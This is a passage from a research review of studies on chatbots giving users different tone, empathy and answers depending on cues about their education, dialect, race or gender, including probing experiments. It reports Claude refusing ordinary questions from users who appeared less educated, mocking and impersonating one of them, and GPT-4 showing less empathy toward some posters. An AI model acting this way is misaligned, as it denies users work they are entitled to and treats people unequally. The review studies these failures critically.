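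Several examples also suggest that Claude was confused about who was speaking. When asked about the amniotic egg, it began "Well shucks" and said its own expertise was in car repair and whittling, which are Jimmy's hobbies. When asked about investing, it replied that "in my village" people didn't worry about such complicated money matters. Claude seems to have treated the biography as a role to play. A real Jimmy might well feel mocked, and the accent Claude put on is a stereotype whatever the cause. But impersonating a user is a different fault from looking down on him, and it would probably happen less often if it were clear to the model that the biography described someone else.

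Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest several causes in training, none of which they tested. The training text may carry the common human prejudice that non-native speakers are less intelligent and less competent. During post-training, raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, so that a model learns to give less accurate answers to users who seem uneducated. Post-training may also discourage a model from answering people it might misinform. Claude's refusals fit this last explanation better than the one about raters, which should lead to wrong answers rather than refusals.

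### Empathy in replies to mental health posts

A request for emotional support calls for more warmth than an exam question does. In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-4's replies to posts from 26 mental health forums on Reddit. They rated each reply's empathy as none, weak or strong on three dimensions from psychology research: whether it expressed warmth or concern, showed an understanding of the person's feelings, and tried to explore those feelings further.

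Two licensed clinical psychologists rated replies to 50 posts, some by GPT-4 and some by Reddit users, without knowing which were which. They found GPT-4 warmer and better at exploring feelings, and the study reports that it was 48% better at encouraging positive change. One psychologist thought its replies were too direct. Gabriel's team suggests that GPT-4, which has no experiences of its own to share, tends to act as an adviser and may seem to be "talking down" to patients, an explanation that would apply to patients in general. The team masked all demographic details before the psychologists saw the posts, so the ratings provide no evidence about race.

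The comparisons by race rely on automatic scores. The team trained a small language model for each dimension on replies that people had labeled. On labeled replies held back from training, these classifiers scored between 80.5 and 92.7 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure. This test covered only whether they could tell some empathy from none, so they may be less reliable at telling weak empathy from strong.

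The researchers looked for a racial gap in two ways and got quite different results. In a controlled test, they took 11 posts from which GPT-4 could infer nothing about the writer and made versions that revealed race and gender. Some stated them outright ("I am a 32yo Black woman"), while others only implied them, for example by mentioning natural hair. On an empathy scale that appears to run from 0 to 2, GPT-4's responses averaged 0.53 for the original posts and between 0.47 and 0.55 for the altered ones. The average was 0.50 across the four Black versions and 0.51 across the four White versions. Scores for crowd workers who answered the same posts varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54.

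The larger gap appeared with unedited real posts. Gabriel and colleagues used GPT-4 to infer each writer's race, and it labeled 253 posts as by Black writers, 58 as by Asian writers, 47 as by White writers and 520 as unknown. They also tested GPT-3.5 and a model trained on mental health data. With almost every combination of model and prompt, replies to writers labeled Black were significantly less empathetic than replies to writers of unknown race. They found no such differences by age or gender.

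Accounts of the study give different figures for this gap. The abstract of the published version, from November 2024, puts empathy for Black posters 2% to 13% below that for posters of unknown race. The introduction gives gaps of 2% to 15% for Black posters and 5% to 17% for Asian posters, compared with White posters or those of unknown race, and MIT News' *Study reveals AI chatbots can detect race* repeats those figures. Both ranges for Black posters appear in the first version, so neither is a later correction. The introduction's range may be wider because it includes the comparison with White posters. The abstract's claim that Black posters received less empathy than any other group is hard to reconcile with the introduction's larger gap for Asian posters.

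For Black posters, 2% to 13% is the better range to quote because it is based on a single, fairly large comparison group. In the controlled test, 13% of GPT-4's average is about 0.07 points, which is the gap that would result if one reply in five dropped by one level on one of the three dimensions.

It is also unclear whether race caused the gap in empathy. The real posts came from different people with different problems, and posts that reveal the writer's race may be about topics that draw different replies. Reddit users were also slightly less empathetic toward the same Black and Asian posters, which could mean that people and models share a prejudice or that the content of the posts caused the difference. The controlled test removes this problem and finds almost no gap. But it used only 11 posts and added about a phrase to each, while a real post may contain many cues. The study is good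 evidence that some people received less warmth, but weak evidence that GPT-4 was reacting to their race.

The team asked the model to reply in the style of a social media post, a mental health forum or a clinician, and these styles changed the overall level of empathy. They also told the model either to disregard the poster's race, gender and age or to use them. According to MIT News, only the instruction to use them left no significant difference between groups.

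This is nearly the reverse of what OpenAI does, which is to tell ChatGPT that a user's profile is almost always irrelevant. It makes some sense if the model was already reacting to race unprompted, because an explicit instruction could replace an automatic reaction with a deliberate one. But a gap that isn't statistically significant may still exist. The classifiers would also give the top score to a reply that was warm but full of clichés about the poster's background.

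### Caricatures and stored profiles

The biography experiment is unrealistic in that hardly anyone talks to a chatbot the way Alexei does, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept. They couldn't find suitable biographies of less educated people online, so they had a language model generate them. They acknowledge that models tend to caricature the people they imitate, which may have exaggerated the results. The biographies also mix two cues. Jimmy's "schoolin'" reveals both his education and his dialect, so most of the results can't separate the effect of what he says from the effect of how he says it.

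For educated users, the researchers created more realistic profiles by adapting the website biographies of real PhD students. They kept the original wording and typos but changed the names, countries and universities. Claude scored 92.9% on SciQ for the Iranian man and 91.3% for the Iranian woman, against 95.6% with no biography. On TruthfulQA, it did better for the Chinese students than with no biography. So a believable profile can affect a model's answers, but the effect here was a few points rather than 26. Claude's refusals to highly educated users contained almost no condescension, so the evidence for condescension comes from the artificial biographies.

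The number of disparities an experiment finds can depend on how it reveals the user's identity to the model. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of revealing a user's age, gender or race to seven models. The researchers asked the models for medical, legal and salary advice, among other things, and checked 24 combinations of task and trait for significant differences between groups. They found differences in 20 of the 24 when the user stated the trait in the message, but in only 1 when they put a name in the system's instructions. With real people's past conversations, which they consider the most natural cue, they found differences in 9.

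On two tasks, the difference between results for Black and White users even reversed depending on whether the model saw an outright statement of the user's race or a past conversation. Weeber's team thinks a model may take a stated trait as a sign that the user wants a tailored answer. They conclude that experiments with very explicit cues may overestimate how much models vary their replies in practice. They measured the answers rather than their tone, but the type of cue probably affects tone too.

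Memory features weaken the objection somewhat. If a user once mentions that she left school early, the system may place that fact before every later question. Abeliuk and colleagues point out that a test of a single exchange catches only the first appearance of such a cue. Still, a stored note would probably be a plain statement of fact, not a paragraph in dialect. It would also tend to sit outside the user's message, and Weeber and colleagues found weaker effects for cues placed there, although they note that an earlier study found the opposite.

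A stated profile can also be a good reason to answer differently. Abeliuk's team gives the example of a vice president of strategy at a consulting firm, whose title signals high status but also indicates which advice might be useful. The exam questions have the same right answer for everyone, but when users ask about careers or emotional support, a difference in tone could be a sensible adjustment.

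### Later experiments

The models in both experiments date from 2023 and 2024. The closest follow-up, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), tested two newer open models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. The user described himself as a sales executive who was a Black, White or Singaporean man, and asked the model to complete a fragment from Wikipedia in one sentence. Compared with the White user, Gemma refused the Black user 7.5 percentage points more often and the Singaporean user 1.8 points less often. Qwen did not refuse any of the requests.

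Gemma's failures to complete the sentence were mostly unlike Claude's refusals. Of 1,743 failures across all conditions, 38 were outright refusals, and the White profile drew the most of these (15). In the rest, Gemma responded without doing the task, for example with a request for the full prompt. This happened 95 times out of about 2,200 when the user gave no profile, 630 times for the Black profile, and 848 times for the White and Singaporean profiles combined. Any self-description seems to have confused the model, and the Black one confused it most. This is still unequal treatment, since the Black user has to ask again more often, but it's a different problem from a model deliberately withholding an answer.

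Haq and Saldías didn't measure tone toward the user, but they noticed one difference in it. Gemma ended an answer about anarchism in Algeria by wishing the Black executive good luck with his sales work, but didn't do this for the other two.

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) measured tone in two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers posed as eight different people, such as "a younger male immigrant professional", and asked for career advice on 30 topics. Neither model refused any request. The researchers then counted polite phrases and hedges such as "might" and "could", and scored how positive the language was. GPT-4 used about one more hedge in every two replies to younger US-born men than to older US-born women. Llama's language was less positive toward older immigrant women than toward younger immigrant men.

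These differences may be due to chance. Comparing every pair of identities on hedging and positivity in both models takes 112 tests, and the smallest p-value Amiri-Margavi's team reports is 0.012. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one p-value that low. The team did not correct for the number of tests and describes the findings as hypotheses for others to check.

Malik, Sabri and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, varied the user's culture, age and gender across four model families and reported substantial variation in empathy. In one of their examples, a woman from a Confucian culture got a reply that drew on that culture, while a man from an English-speaking culture got help solving the problem. It isn't obvious who was treated better, and a single empathy score would hide the difference between the replies.

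No published study appears to have repeated the biography experiment on current leading models and counted condescending replies. Such a study would not be hard to do, since a judge model can check for condescension directly. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), for example, the judge has a separate label for replies that help the user but assume "low competence". A study that used believable biographies and labeled every reply, not just the refusals, could show whether Claude 3 Opus was an isolated case.

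## Experiments that change how the user writes

A request reveals the user's writing style even when it leaves out their name and background. One person types "Write a cover letter for a nursing job", while another types "I was wondering if maybe we could put together a cover letter?" These ways of phrasing a request differ between groups on average, so some researchers keep the task the same and change only the wording. Such experiments are harder to control than those that replace a name like Ashley with Anthony, because rewording a request can also change what it asks for.

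The best-known studies of dialect test third-person fairness, or how models judge people whose writing they are shown, rather than how models treat a user who writes to them in that dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024), models sentenced imaginary defendants on the basis of their tweets and were harsher on speakers of African American English. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) describes a similar study, in which ten models judged the writers of sentences in four varieties of English as possible tenants, neighbors or roommates.

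### Rewriting workplace requests

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied gendered writing habits and the replies they produce. They took 427 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 then rewrote each request in two ways. The first version added four features that linguists have found more often in women's language than in men's:

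- hedges, such as "maybe" and "sort of"
- tag questions, such as "isn't it?"
- expressive adjectives, such as "lovely"
- collective reference, such as "we" and "our" where "I" would do

The second ("direct") version had fewer hedges than the first ("hedged") version, used "I" instead of "we", and had neutral adjectives, more numbers, and more words like "the" and "some". A request about a British tourist visa became "Could you possibly help us out by drafting a cover letter" in the hedged version and "Write a cover letter" in the direct one. Many men hedge, and the researchers note that their results apply to anyone who writes this way.

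Three people compared 60 of the rewrites with the originals and judged, by majority vote, that 57 asked for the same task. The sample excluded long requests, as well as rewrites in which GPT-4 seemed to have answered the request instead of rewording it. If any of those stayed in the main experiment, the check overstates how reliably the rewriting preserved the task.

Some of the paper's rewrites change the task. One user wanted a better cover letter for a sailing instructor. The hedged version of the request added that the letter should sound more engaging and bring out her passion for the water, which is a good reason to write less formally regardless of the hedges.

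In a second check, raters scored how realistic the prompts looked on a five-point scale. Real prompts averaged 4.37, direct rewrites 4.33, and hedged rewrites 3.35, so the experiment compares normal-sounding requests with slightly odd ones. The hedged rewrites also used the features much more heavily than real prompts do. Tag questions appeared in 0.66% of the real WildChat prompts analyzed, while the hedged email requests contained about one for every two prompts.

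### Measuring plainness and formality

Van Koevering and Field scored most of the replies with formulas, which avoids the problem of a judge model that disagrees with people. One of these is the Flesch reading ease score:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. Plain English scores about 60 to 70, and college-level text 30 to 50. The related Flesch–Kincaid formula converts the same two ratios into an American school grade.

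The formality score, called the F-measure, comes from Heylighen and Dewaele (1995), in *Measuring formality through word frequencies*. Each term is a percentage of all the words in the text:

F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) ÷ 2

The idea is that formal writing relies on words that mean the same thing in any context. A reader needs to know the situation to understand "we did it there", but not to understand "the completion of the project in Boston".

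The formal sentence "The purpose of the meeting is a review of annual performance" has roughly the same message as the casual sentence "Maybe we can meet and talk about how we did last year."

| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 11 | 12 |
| Syllables | 18 | 14 |
| Reading ease | 57.2 | 96.0 |
| Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles | 10 (90.9%) | 3 (25.0%) |
| Pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 1 (9.1%) | 8 (66.7%) |
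| F-measure | 90.9 | 29.2 |

For the formal sentence, reading ease is 206.835 − 1.015 × 11 − 84.6 × (18 ÷ 11) = 57.2, and F is (90.9 − 9.1 + 100) ÷ 2 = 90.9.

Whole texts don't reach such extremes. In Heylighen and Dewaele's Dutch data, novels scored 52.5, magazines 62.8 and newspapers 68.1. The documentation for *formality*, a software package that computes the score, quotes their advice that a sample probably needs a few hundred words to be minimally reliable. The emails in this experiment averaged about 200 words, so a single email's score is unreliable, though an average over 200 emails is much less so. Neither formula measures quality, so a clear explanation and a childish one can get the same reading ease score.

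### Plainer and less formal replies

Hedged requests generally got replies that were easier to read and used shorter words. For emails, this held for all four models tested: GPT-4, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. For job applications, the pattern mostly disappeared in Mistral. Resignation letters showed few significant differences in any model, but the study included only 27 of them and could easily have missed a real difference.

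The table gives GPT-4's averages. The formality scores come from the main experiment and the other scores from a repeat with names added. All six differences are statistically significant.

| GPT-4's replies | Hedged request | Direct request |
|---|---|---|
| Formality, emails | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Formality, job applications | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Reading ease, emails | 53.0 | 51.4 |
| Reading ease, job applications | 34.3 | 30.7 |
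| School grade, emails | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| School grade, job applications | 13.3 | 13.7 |

These differences are small. A difference of less than half a school grade would be hard to notice in a single letter. The 2.9-point gap in email formality happens to equal the gap between men's and women's speech in Heylighen and Dewaele's Dutch data (41.6 against 38.7).

The paper's abstract also describes the replies to hedged requests as shorter, but word counts differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails, and that difference was not significant in the repeat. The paper gives inconsistent p-values for the formality of resignation letters, 0.033 in the text and 0.239 in the detailed results.

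Two other measures showed no significant difference for any type of document: the density of polite phrases and a "clout" score, which compares confident words with tentative ones. The politeness result is striking because the hedged requests contained 7 to 60 times as much polite language as the direct ones. This is probably because the letter is addressed to an employer or a colleague, so the model wrote it as politely as that reader would expect.

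This also means that the experiment mostly measures the tone of documents that users will send to other people, and only incidentally the tone the model takes with the users. A plainly written job application isn't condescending to the applicant, though it could affect how an employer sees her. Van Koevering and Field roughly tested this by showing GPT-4 pairs of replies, without the requests, and asking which author seemed more competent. Of 103 usable comparisons, 67 were ties, 25 favored the direct version and 11 favored the hedged one. They consider this preliminary because it covered only part of the data and only GPT-4's replies.

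Some of the gap in formality may come from how the replies open rather than from the letters themselves. In the paper's main example, the reply to "Let's compose an email together" opened with "I'd be happy to help you compose an email", while the reply to the direct request started with the email itself. The paper doesn't mention removing such openings before scoring. A chatty sentence or two would make a reply look less formal even if the email below it was identical.

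### Mirroring as an explanation

The simplest explanation for plainer replies is mirroring, where a model matches the style of the text it is answering, as people do with each other. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models take over one speaker's lines in film scripts, radio interviews and everyday dialogues. The models' replies usually matched the previous line in length and style more closely than a random line from the same collection did, and often more closely than the original human speaker's reply had. Post-trained models generally mirrored less than models without post-training.

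Van Koevering and Field tested for mirroring by checking how well a request's score predicted the reply's score on the same measure. They report R², the share of the variation in the replies' scores that the requests' scores predict. The highest R² was 34%, for the number of different words in job applications. For reading ease, it was 25% in job applications and 8% in emails. For formality, it never exceeded about 8%. They conclude that simple mirroring can't account for the differences.

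That conclusion doesn't follow, because even a weak tendency to mirror the request's formality could produce the whole gap between replies to the two versions. Replies vary for many reasons, above all the letter's topic, and the gap is only a small part of that variation. The hedged and direct email requests differed by about 15 points in formality, while the replies differed by 2.9, so GPT-4 would only have to mirror about a fifth of the difference. A stronger test would compare hedged and direct requests that are equally formal and see whether the replies still differ.

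A second test checked whether the replies were plainer because they repeated the added features. There was some repetition, with emails written for hedged requests containing an average of 1.5 hedges, against 1.0 for direct requests. But the four features together predicted less than 1% of the variation in the emails' reading ease, and in the statistical analysis they accounted for only part of the effect on a few measures. Repeated words alone are therefore unlikely to explain the easier language, although a model could still mirror the general style without repeating specific words.

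The politeness result is better evidence that the models don't copy every feature of a user's style, since the requests differed greatly in politeness but the replies showed no detectable difference. Longer requests also tended to get shorter replies. Partial mirroring plausibly explains the gap in formality, but it doesn't explain everything the models did.

If mirroring is the cause, the model may not associate hedging with women at all. Women who hedge more would still get less formal letters on average, but so would men who hedge. The fix would then be to change how the model responds to a user's style rather than what it infers about gender.

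### Names at the end of the letter

To compare style with an explicit gender cue, the researchers added "Sign off as" and a common man's or woman's name to every request. Hedged and direct requests each appeared with both kinds of name. The name's gender made no significant difference to any measure of complexity in any type of document, and it didn't change the effect of style. The differences between hedged and direct requests were about the same size as before.

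This fits OpenAI's results, in which responses to female names used simpler language in about 52% of pairs. An experiment with a few hundred requests would probably miss a difference that small. So the study shows that names have a much smaller effect than the rewrites, not that they have no effect.

The comparison also favors style, because a name is only a word or two at the end of the request, while the rewriting changed the wording throughout and added several hedges. A fairer comparison might use as much hedging as ordinary requests contain, which would presumably have a smaller effect.

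### Looking inside a small model

Van Koevering and Field also examined the internal activity of Llama 3.2 3B, which processes text in 28 layers. At each layer, the model represents every word or word fragment as a list of 3,072 numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged these over each request and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the averages whether the request was hedged or direct. At the fifth layer, the probe was right for 98.8% of the requests left out of its training. A similar probe for the gender of the sign-off name was right 71.7% of the time at the same layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

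A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identifies this as a main limitation of the method, because the probe is separate from the model and may pick up patterns that play no part in the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, demonstrated the problem by removing components of the activations in a model answering true-or-false questions. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of the answers, while removing ones that mattered mainly to the probe changed about 6%.

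The 98.8% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because a simple word count could probably separate most of the requests. GPT-4 had filled one set with "maybe" and "isn't it?" and removed them from the other. The probe learned to tell these two kinds of rewrite apart, not men's writing from women's. The lower figure for names may be partly due to the averaging, since one name contributes little to an average over a whole request.

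The paper's abstract goes further and describes names and writing style as encoded in the same representational space. The evidence is that both probes did best at the fifth layer. But a layer can hold many unrelated kinds of information, and elsewhere the paper describes the two as largely independent. One way to test for a shared representation would be to train a probe on names and see whether it classified hedged requests as female, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

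Researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out what affects the output. The standard method is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) explains with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the second prompt but replaces one of its activations with the corresponding activation from the first. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation carried the information that separates the two answers.

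For 1,034 pairs of requests, Van Koevering and Field replaced the model's activations from the hedged version with those from the direct version, one layer at a time. They measured how much this changed the model's next-word probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The divergence was largest in the early layers, at about 6.4 to 6.6, and fell to 5.4 by layer 22. They conclude that early layers contribute most to the effect of style.

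This is weaker evidence than the Eiffel Tower case, where the output moves toward a specific answer. KL divergence counts any change, including a change to nonsense, and the paper doesn't report whether patching made the replies more formal or harder to read. The values are also very large. Of the interventions by Tiwari and colleagues, the one that changed the most answers moved the next-word probabilities by only 0.11 on the same kind of measure. Hedged and direct requests differ in length and wording, so swapping activations between them may simply have scrambled the text.

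*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends controls for this reason, such as patching in unrelated activations to see how much disruption any swap causes. Without such a control, the experiment shows only that changing early layers changes the output, which would be true of almost any difference between two prompts.

The researchers also tried adding the difference between hedged and direct activations while the model was writing. A moderate push toward hedging produced text full of "I'm not sure" and "I think", so this part of the activations affects style. A strong push in either direction produced gibberish. They infer that the model's representation of writing style overlaps with information it needs to write coherently.

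### Evidence from real conversations

The rewrites were artificial, and by late 2026 all four models were old and most were small. Studies of people's own writing avoid the first problem, but none measures the tone of the replies.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots. The dataset records each person's gender, ethnicity, age and other details. The researchers followed each conversation with the same first-person questions, such as whether to see a doctor about a two-day headache. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B had to answer yes or no, or give a dollar figure for salary questions.

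Llama 3's answers differed significantly between Black and White users on just under half of the medical questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In some subjects, the models' answers differed by gender or ethnicity on more than half the questions.

The average effects were small, though with thousands of conversations per question, even a slight difference is detectable. The largest average gap in recommended salary was just over $400. For yes-or-no questions, the average effects of gender and ethnicity were mostly below about 0.1 in log odds, which would move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52.5%. The researchers had also picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence changes the answer most easily.

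The differences varied in direction. Both models were somewhat more likely to tell most non-White groups than White users to seek medical help, but less likely to tell older people than younger ones. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men.

The study can't separate style from content, although its title attributes these differences to how people talk. Some participants may have stated their identity outright. People from different groups may also have discussed different subjects, especially since the organizers had asked for many of the conversations to be about values or controversial issues. Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't analyze which cues caused the differences. Their result is good evidence that an earlier conversation can change an answer that should stay the same, but weaker evidence that phrasing causes the change.

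In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) studied how different people write to chatbots. They surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and the United States, who placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder and supplied 6,482 of their past prompts.

| Self-described class | Words per prompt | Concreteness (1 to 5) | Prompts with greetings or thanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 27.0 | 2.66 | 6.3% |
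| Middle | 22.3 | 2.63 | 5.1% |
| Upper | 18.4 | 2.57 | 4.3% |

The difference in length between the lower and upper groups was statistically significant, as was the upper group's more abstract vocabulary. The difference in greetings and thanks was not significant, although the abstract presents it as a finding. The groups also asked about different things. On finance, one lower-class user asked how to reduce debt, while an upper-class user asked how long to invest.

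A simple classifier could only weakly detect class from the wording, scoring 39 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, against 25 for always guessing the most common class. So the cues exist in ordinary use, but they are much fainter than the ones GPT-4 wrote into the hedged requests. Bassignana and colleagues didn't study the replies, so their results don't show whether the different prompts led to different treatment.

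*Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) examined real coding prompts written by men and women, along with the quality of the resulting code. The women used more hedges, mostly words like "could" and "might", but code quality and satisfaction with the code did not differ between men and women. This doesn't contradict the workplace experiment, because code leaves less room for tone than a cover letter does. It suggests that the effect of hedging depends heavily on the task.

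### Why style can matter when names don't

The wording of a request is a much better clue to the kind of reply someone wants than their name is. "Could we maybe work on this together?" reads as an invitation to collaborate, and a person might answer it more casually than an order. The human conversations used to train a model include many examples of this. Style is also present throughout a request, so it can affect the reply in many small ways even if no part of the model infers the user's gender.

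Developers can also find names more easily than writing styles. They can automatically swap or delete a name, or instruct a model to ignore the user's profile, but no one can remove a writing style without rewriting the request. A chatbot could therefore pass a test that sends the same request under two names and still write plainer letters for women on average. Removing names from stored profiles wouldn't prevent this.

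Telling users to write more directly would put the burden on the people who may be getting worse results. Van Koevering and Field consider having the system rewrite every request into a standard style, but warn that this could be paternalistic and override what the user wants. It would also be hard to do well, since GPT-4's rewrites in their experiment sometimes changed the task.

Changing the model's internal activity can backfire. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested three small models in simulated conversations about stereotyped foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. When the user had stated a group, the researchers could push the model's internal representation of the user back toward that group. When the user hadn't, they tried pushing it toward "no information", but the model then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in reply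 to prompts such as a request for a story about the user's culture. Most people who write in a particular style never state their group, so they are in the second situation.

Van Koevering and Field's preferred solution is to train models to write for the reader of the document instead of matching the style of the request. A cover letter would then suit the employer however the applicant asked for it, as the politeness of the letters already did. This works less well when the user is the reader, as with the algebra student. The wording of the student's question may be the best available clue to how much explanation they need, and a model that ignored it would lose that information along with the demographic cue.

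## How users perceive and react to the differences

A readability formula can score one letter as plainer than another without any reader noticing or minding. Researchers have to ask people whether they hear condescension in a chatbot's replies, and they have to compare people who received condescending replies with people who didn't to learn whether it affects them. In some studies, researchers have asked people what they perceive. Evidence of effects comes mostly from research on related subjects, such as voice assistants that mishear people.

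### Ratings by native speakers

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith et al., 2024), native speakers of ten varieties of English rated ChatGPT's replies to messages in their own variety. Two of the varieties were Standard American and Standard British English. The other eight were minoritized, meaning they have less prestige: African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. The messages covered everyday matters, such as how the writer was doing or where to go in a city.

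The speakers rated 879 examples from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Each person saw twelve replies. GPT-3.5 wrote six by default and three under instructions to match the style of the message, and GPT-4 wrote three under the same instructions. At least 11 speakers of each variety took part, and no reply had more than two raters.

The study's best-known figures describe only GPT-3.5's default replies. The researchers never tested GPT-4 without the instruction to imitate.

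| Quality | Average rating for minoritized varieties, compared with standard ones |
|---|---|
| Demeaning content | 25% higher |
| Stereotyping | 19% higher |
| Condescension | 15% higher |
| Respect | 10% higher |
| Comprehension of the message | 9% lower |
| Naturalness | 8% lower |
| Warmth and friendliness | Similar for most varieties |

The six numerical differences are statistically significant. They are differences in average ratings, so the 15% figure for condescension doesn't mean that 15% more of the replies were condescending. If replies to standard English averaged 2 out of 5, a 15% higher rating would be 2.3.

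The most consistent difference was in condescension. Speakers of all eight minoritized varieties rated the replies as more condescending than American and British speakers rated theirs, and Jamaican and Singaporean speakers gave the highest ratings.

Oddly, the same replies also scored higher for respect. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that raters may hear standard English itself as respectful. GPT-3.5 answered almost everyone in standard English, and its replies kept 78% of the distinctive American features in the messages they answered but only 2% to 16% of the features of minoritized varieties. A reply can also be courteous and still condescending.

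Warm replies can still come across as stereotyping. Irish speakers rated the replies highest for warmth and friendliness, but they were also among those who found them most stereotyping.

Speakers of African American English were an exception. They did not find the replies more stereotyping than speakers of standard English did, and their ratings for demeaning content were among the lowest of the minoritized varieties. This is surprising because most earlier evidence of dialect bias in language models concerns African American English. Fleisig's team wondered whether OpenAI had worked on the problem but found no confirmation.

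For minoritized varieties, asking GPT-3.5 to write in the user's style raised stereotyping ratings by about 10% and lowered comprehension by 6%. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but their stereotyping ratings were another 14% higher for minoritized varieties and 39% higher for standard varieties. The gap between the groups narrowed because stereotyping ratings rose more for standard varieties, which is a reason to look at the level of a problem as well as the disparity.

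The comparison between varieties is weaker than it looks in the table, because the types of message differed. The standard American and British messages were Reddit posts about cities, while most of the others were personal letters, and the African American and Singaporean ones were tweets and text messages. A chatbot has to answer a family letter more personally than a question about restaurants, which gives it more chances to sound patronizing.

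Each variety also had different raters. If Kenyan and American raters differ on what deserves a 4 for condescension, the averages will differ even for identical replies. The two groups of standard English speakers disagreed by more than a quarter of a point on demeaning content, the quality with the largest headline gap. A stronger design would have had the same people rate replies to both kinds of English without knowing which was which.

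Finally, the raters were judging replies to other people's messages, so they had no problem of their own to solve, and the survey had primed them to look for stereotypes and condescension. One Nigerian speaker was pleased that ChatGPT seemed to respond "like people like me", while another felt a bit stereotyped. The study is good evidence that native speakers can hear condescension in such replies, and moderate evidence that speakers of minoritized varieties hear more of it, but it doesn't measure how a condescending reply affects the person who asked the question.

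### Being misheard by a voice assistant

Researchers know more about how people react to speech recognition, which makes more errors for some groups than for others. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, had 30 African American users keep a diary of their experiences with voice technology for two weeks. When errors occurred, 23 participants felt frustrated, 15 felt angry and 10 felt anxious. All but two had changed the way they spoke to be understood.

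These percentages can't be generalized to Black users, because the researchers included only people who already believed the way they spoke caused the errors. The study also had no comparison group, and White users get angry with voice assistants too. The paper concludes that participants attributed errors to their race rather than to the system, but its results are more mixed. Most participants blamed the technology, and only six said their racial identity came to mind when an error occurred.

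Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed a larger group of 215 people who spoke underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and on the Gulf Coast. Just over half reported feeling excluded on cultural, ethnic or racial grounds, and 27% felt self-conscious about their speech. Half said they sometimes gave up on the technology when it failed. Many blamed themselves even though they knew the system was at fault. One participant in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." This survey had no comparison group either.

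An experiment can separate the effect of errors from differences in who complains about them. In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023), Wenzel and colleagues recruited 54 Black and 54 White people who often used voice technology and asked them to try a new assistant over Zoom. A researcher secretly operated it and played scripted replies, so the errors didn't depend on how anyone spoke. For a randomly chosen half of each group, the assistant got 5 of 14 requests wrong, about the error rate that earlier tests had found for Black speakers. For the other half, it got one wrong.

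Black participants who encountered more errors were more self-conscious afterwards than those who encountered fewer. They also reported less positive emotion, lower self-esteem and a lower opinion of the social groups they belonged to. White participants showed little change on most measures, although their self-esteem fell somewhat.

The ratings of the assistant show how large the difference was.

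| Average rating of the assistant | Few errors | Many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 5.30 | 4.46 |
| White participants | 4.77 | 5.06 |

The increase among White participants is small enough to be chance. Cohen's *d* makes the drop among Black participants comparable with results from other studies. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Here *d* is 0.84 ÷ 0.875, or 0.96. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The true effect could be a good deal smaller, because each cell of the table has only 27 people. The study also measured feelings only once, right after the session.

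None of this can be applied directly to tone. A speech recognition error stops people from getting what they asked for, and they notice at once. The second algebra student gets a correct answer and may not notice anything unusual about it. A condescending explanation might hurt more, though, because it implies a judgment of the user's ability, which "I didn't understand what you said" does not.

The finding that the same treatment can affect groups differently is likely to carry over. All the participants encountered scripted errors, but the errors mattered more to people who had probably had similar trouble before. Similarly, if a chatbot gives two students the same easy explanation, it might slightly annoy one and badly discourage another who is used to being underestimated.

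### Replies in the user's own dialect

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot pleases people by talking the way they do. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the color of a woman's watch. A simulated chatbot offered suggestions in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own dialect or slang for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves, and the researchers measured reliance by counting acceptances.

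The table gives the effects as *d*. Positive numbers favor the standard English version.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
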